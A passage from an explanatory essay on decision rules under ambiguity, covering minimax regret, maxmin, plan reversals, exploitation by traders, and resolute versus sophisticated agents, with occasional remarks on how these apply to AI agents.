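For minimax regret, Rosenthal finds that treatment problems are manipulable only if the policymaker can't randomise. If the researcher reveals nothing, every treatment could fall short by the full range of outcomes, so all of them count as optimal. A policymaker who can randomise mixes the treatments equally. With two treatments, this halves the largest possible shortfall. If the researcher's preferred treatment is the worst possible and the other is the best possible, no truthful report can make this policymaker choose the preferred treatment outright. But in the example where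 the researcher reveals only the bottom row, the randomising policymaker still gives the inferior treatment 55% of the time. Rosenthal also notes that real policymakers rarely randomise.

Pre-registration helps under any rule because researchers have to say what they will report before they see the data. Rosenthal cites a 2012 study by Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, whose registered plan ruled out analyses that would have made the same programme look either helpful or harmful. An AI agent could similarly require its sources to agree in advance which records they will supply. Bayesians need such protection too, because someone who chooses which experiment to run can influence a Bayesian who knows exactly what that person is doing, as Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in their 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion.

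### Paying to change plans

In Ellsberg's urn problem, an agent that updates each distribution separately abandons its bet on "black or yellow" when it learns that the ball isn't yellow. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses this kind of reversal to show that a maxmin agent can end up with a bet that is worse in every case than one it could have had.

A trader can profit from the reversal without taking any risk. Suppose winning bets pay 10 and the agent holds a bet on "red or yellow":

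1. The trader offers to exchange it for "black or yellow" for a fee of 1. This raises the maxmin agent's guaranteed expected payoff from 3.33 to 5.67, so it accepts.
2. The trader reveals whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win and the trader keeps the fee.
3. If it isn't, the trader offers to change the bet back for another fee of 1. The agent now prefers red, so it accepts.

The agent has lost 1 if the ball is yellow and 2 if it isn't, compared with keeping its original bet. It would have paid up to 3.33 for each trade. An agent that minimises its largest average regret would also make both trades, paying up to 2 for each.

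Minimax regret can cause a reversal even when the agent learns nothing. In an example from Halpern and Leung's 2015 paper, a student has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. These payoffs fit their conditions:

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret on day 1 | Largest regret on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 | – |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
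| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

On the first day, the student plans to play and then study the next day. By the second day, studying both days is no longer possible. A student who drops that option from the comparison has less to regret about not studying, and so plays again. A maxmin student would study on the second day as planned.

### Keeping to a plan

Al-Najjar and Weinstein call an agent naive if it makes plans without foreseeing that it will change them. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, defends ambiguity-averse choice against their wider critique but agrees that naive choice isn't rational. They disagree about agents that take steps to avoid naive choice.

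A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it. It pays for the first exchange and refuses the second, so its guaranteed payoff is 5.67. The student can avoid a reversal by keeping the option of studying both days in the comparison, even though it is no longer available. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping all such options prevents reversals if the agent learns nothing new. If it learns something, its beliefs must also meet a condition that makes the regret calculated before the news consistent with the regrets calculated after it.

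But sometimes an agent has good reason to abandon its plan. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) discusses a trial in which a fair coin assigns each patient to one of two treatments. The minimax-regret plan scores each treatment as its number of successes minus half its number of patients, then picks the one with the higher score. If one treatment succeeds in 550 of 1,000 patients and the other in 99 of 100, the scores are 50 and 49, so the plan picks the treatment with a 55% success rate over the one with a 99% success rate.

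The plan is optimal against priors under which the treatments differ by about 2.3 percentage points, but the difference in the data is 44 points. A fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly, so this case is not a serious practical worry. In Lim and Park's simulations, however, the plan had a non-negligible chance of rejecting a treatment that a standard test favoured, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

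The infra-Bayesian update and the other consistent updating rules for maxmin also keep the agent to its original plan, so it doesn't want to pay for the second exchange. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such agents respond to sunk costs. Suppose an agent can pay a fee in advance so that its bet will also pay 10 if the ball is yellow. If the fee is 3, the agent pays it and chooses black after learning that the ball isn't yellow. If the fee is 4, the agent doesn't pay it and chooses red after the same news. The choice after the news is the same in both cases, apart from the money already spent. Siniscalchi replies that such rules deliberately make choices depend on context, although he shares some of the misgivings. The sunk-cost behaviour is odd, but it doesn't let the trader collect a second fee.

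A sophisticated agent, like the diner who foresaw ordering the stir-fry, declines the first exchange because it knows it would later pay to reverse that exchange. This avoids a sure loss, but the agent is guaranteed only 3.33, compared with 5.67 for the resolute agent.

Sophistication can also make an agent reject free information. Suppose the agent can choose between red and black either before or after learning whether the ball is yellow, and a yellow ball wins in every case. If it chooses now, it bets on black and guarantees 6.67. It knows that if it waits, it will choose red, which guarantees only 3.33. A maxmin agent would therefore pay an adversary up to 3.33 to withhold the news.

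Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it irrational to pay to avoid information. Siniscalchi answers that the agent isn't averse to information itself. If it could commit to a plan, information could never hurt it, because it could always plan to ignore the news. By declining the news, the agent gives up whatever the news is worth so that it can carry out its plan. In another version of the problem, yellow wins only if the agent bets on red or gets the chance to bet on yellow after the news. The news is then useful, but its value exactly offsets the harm from the agent changing its mind. Siniscalchi's answer explains why the agent pays to avoid the news, but the agent still loses that money.

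Lim and Park propose a compromise in which the agent uses a worst-case rule after seeing the data and plans for this from the start. This makes its plans consistent without requiring a prior over the possible states of the world. The agent still needs a probability for each possible set of data, so it is partly Bayesian.

### Do these losses show that the rules are irrational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person wouldn't regret it after having the decision explained to them. They think anyone who saw the consequences of maxmin over time would be embarrassed. Siniscalchi accepts the test but thinks a person could pass it, because someone who knows that they will change their mind, and still holds the same preferences after careful thought, isn't making a mistake by their own standards. An AI agent's losses matter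 whether or not it would be embarrassed, because the people it works for would bear them.

The LessWrong post *Knightian uncertainty* argues that a Bayesian could make the same choices as a maxmin agent only by having very strange priors, and that this counts against the maxmin rule. Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that strange beliefs aren't a loss, and ask for a case where the maxmin agent loses something.

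A maxmin agent can lose out by making each decision separately. Suppose bet A pays 10 under one model and 0 under another, and bet B does the reverse. A fair coin picks one of the bets, and the agent is then offered a choice between that bet with a bonus of 1 and a second coin toss that decides between A and B without a bonus. A maxmin agent that waits for the offer before deciding always takes the toss, because the toss guarantees an average of 5 and the single bet guarantees only 1. But always taking the bet with the bonus would give an average of 6 under either model. An agent using minimax regret takes the bonus, and so does a maxmin agent that chooses its whole policy in advance.

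Al-Najjar and Weinstein also concede that avoiding ambiguous bets is a sensible habit when an opponent may be able to manipulate the odds. They think people avoid these bets for that reason, and that the habit is a mistake only when nobody can manipulate the odds. An AI agent that deals with strangers online often faces opponents who may be able to do this.

A Bayesian avoids the trader's round trip, because Bayes' rule keeps its plans consistent. But if its models are wrong, anyone with more accurate beliefs can still exploit it. In the original slot-machine example, the agent becomes convinced that the risky arm succeeds 80% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. A trader could sell it tickets that pay 1 if the arm succeeds, at 0.79 each, and make an average profit of 0.19 per ticket for as long as the agent kept buying.

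A maxmin agent that allows for every rate from 0.3 to 0.8 would buy a ticket only at a price below 0.3 and sell one only at a price above 0.8, so this trader couldn't profit from it on average. A minimax regret agent that can't randomise would buy below 0.55 and sell above it. The trader could buy tickets from it at 0.56 and make an average of 0.04 on each. But the maxmin agent is safe only while the true rate is in its interval. If the machine's owner secretly lowered the rate to 0.1, the agent would still pay almost 0.3 for a ticket worth 0.1.
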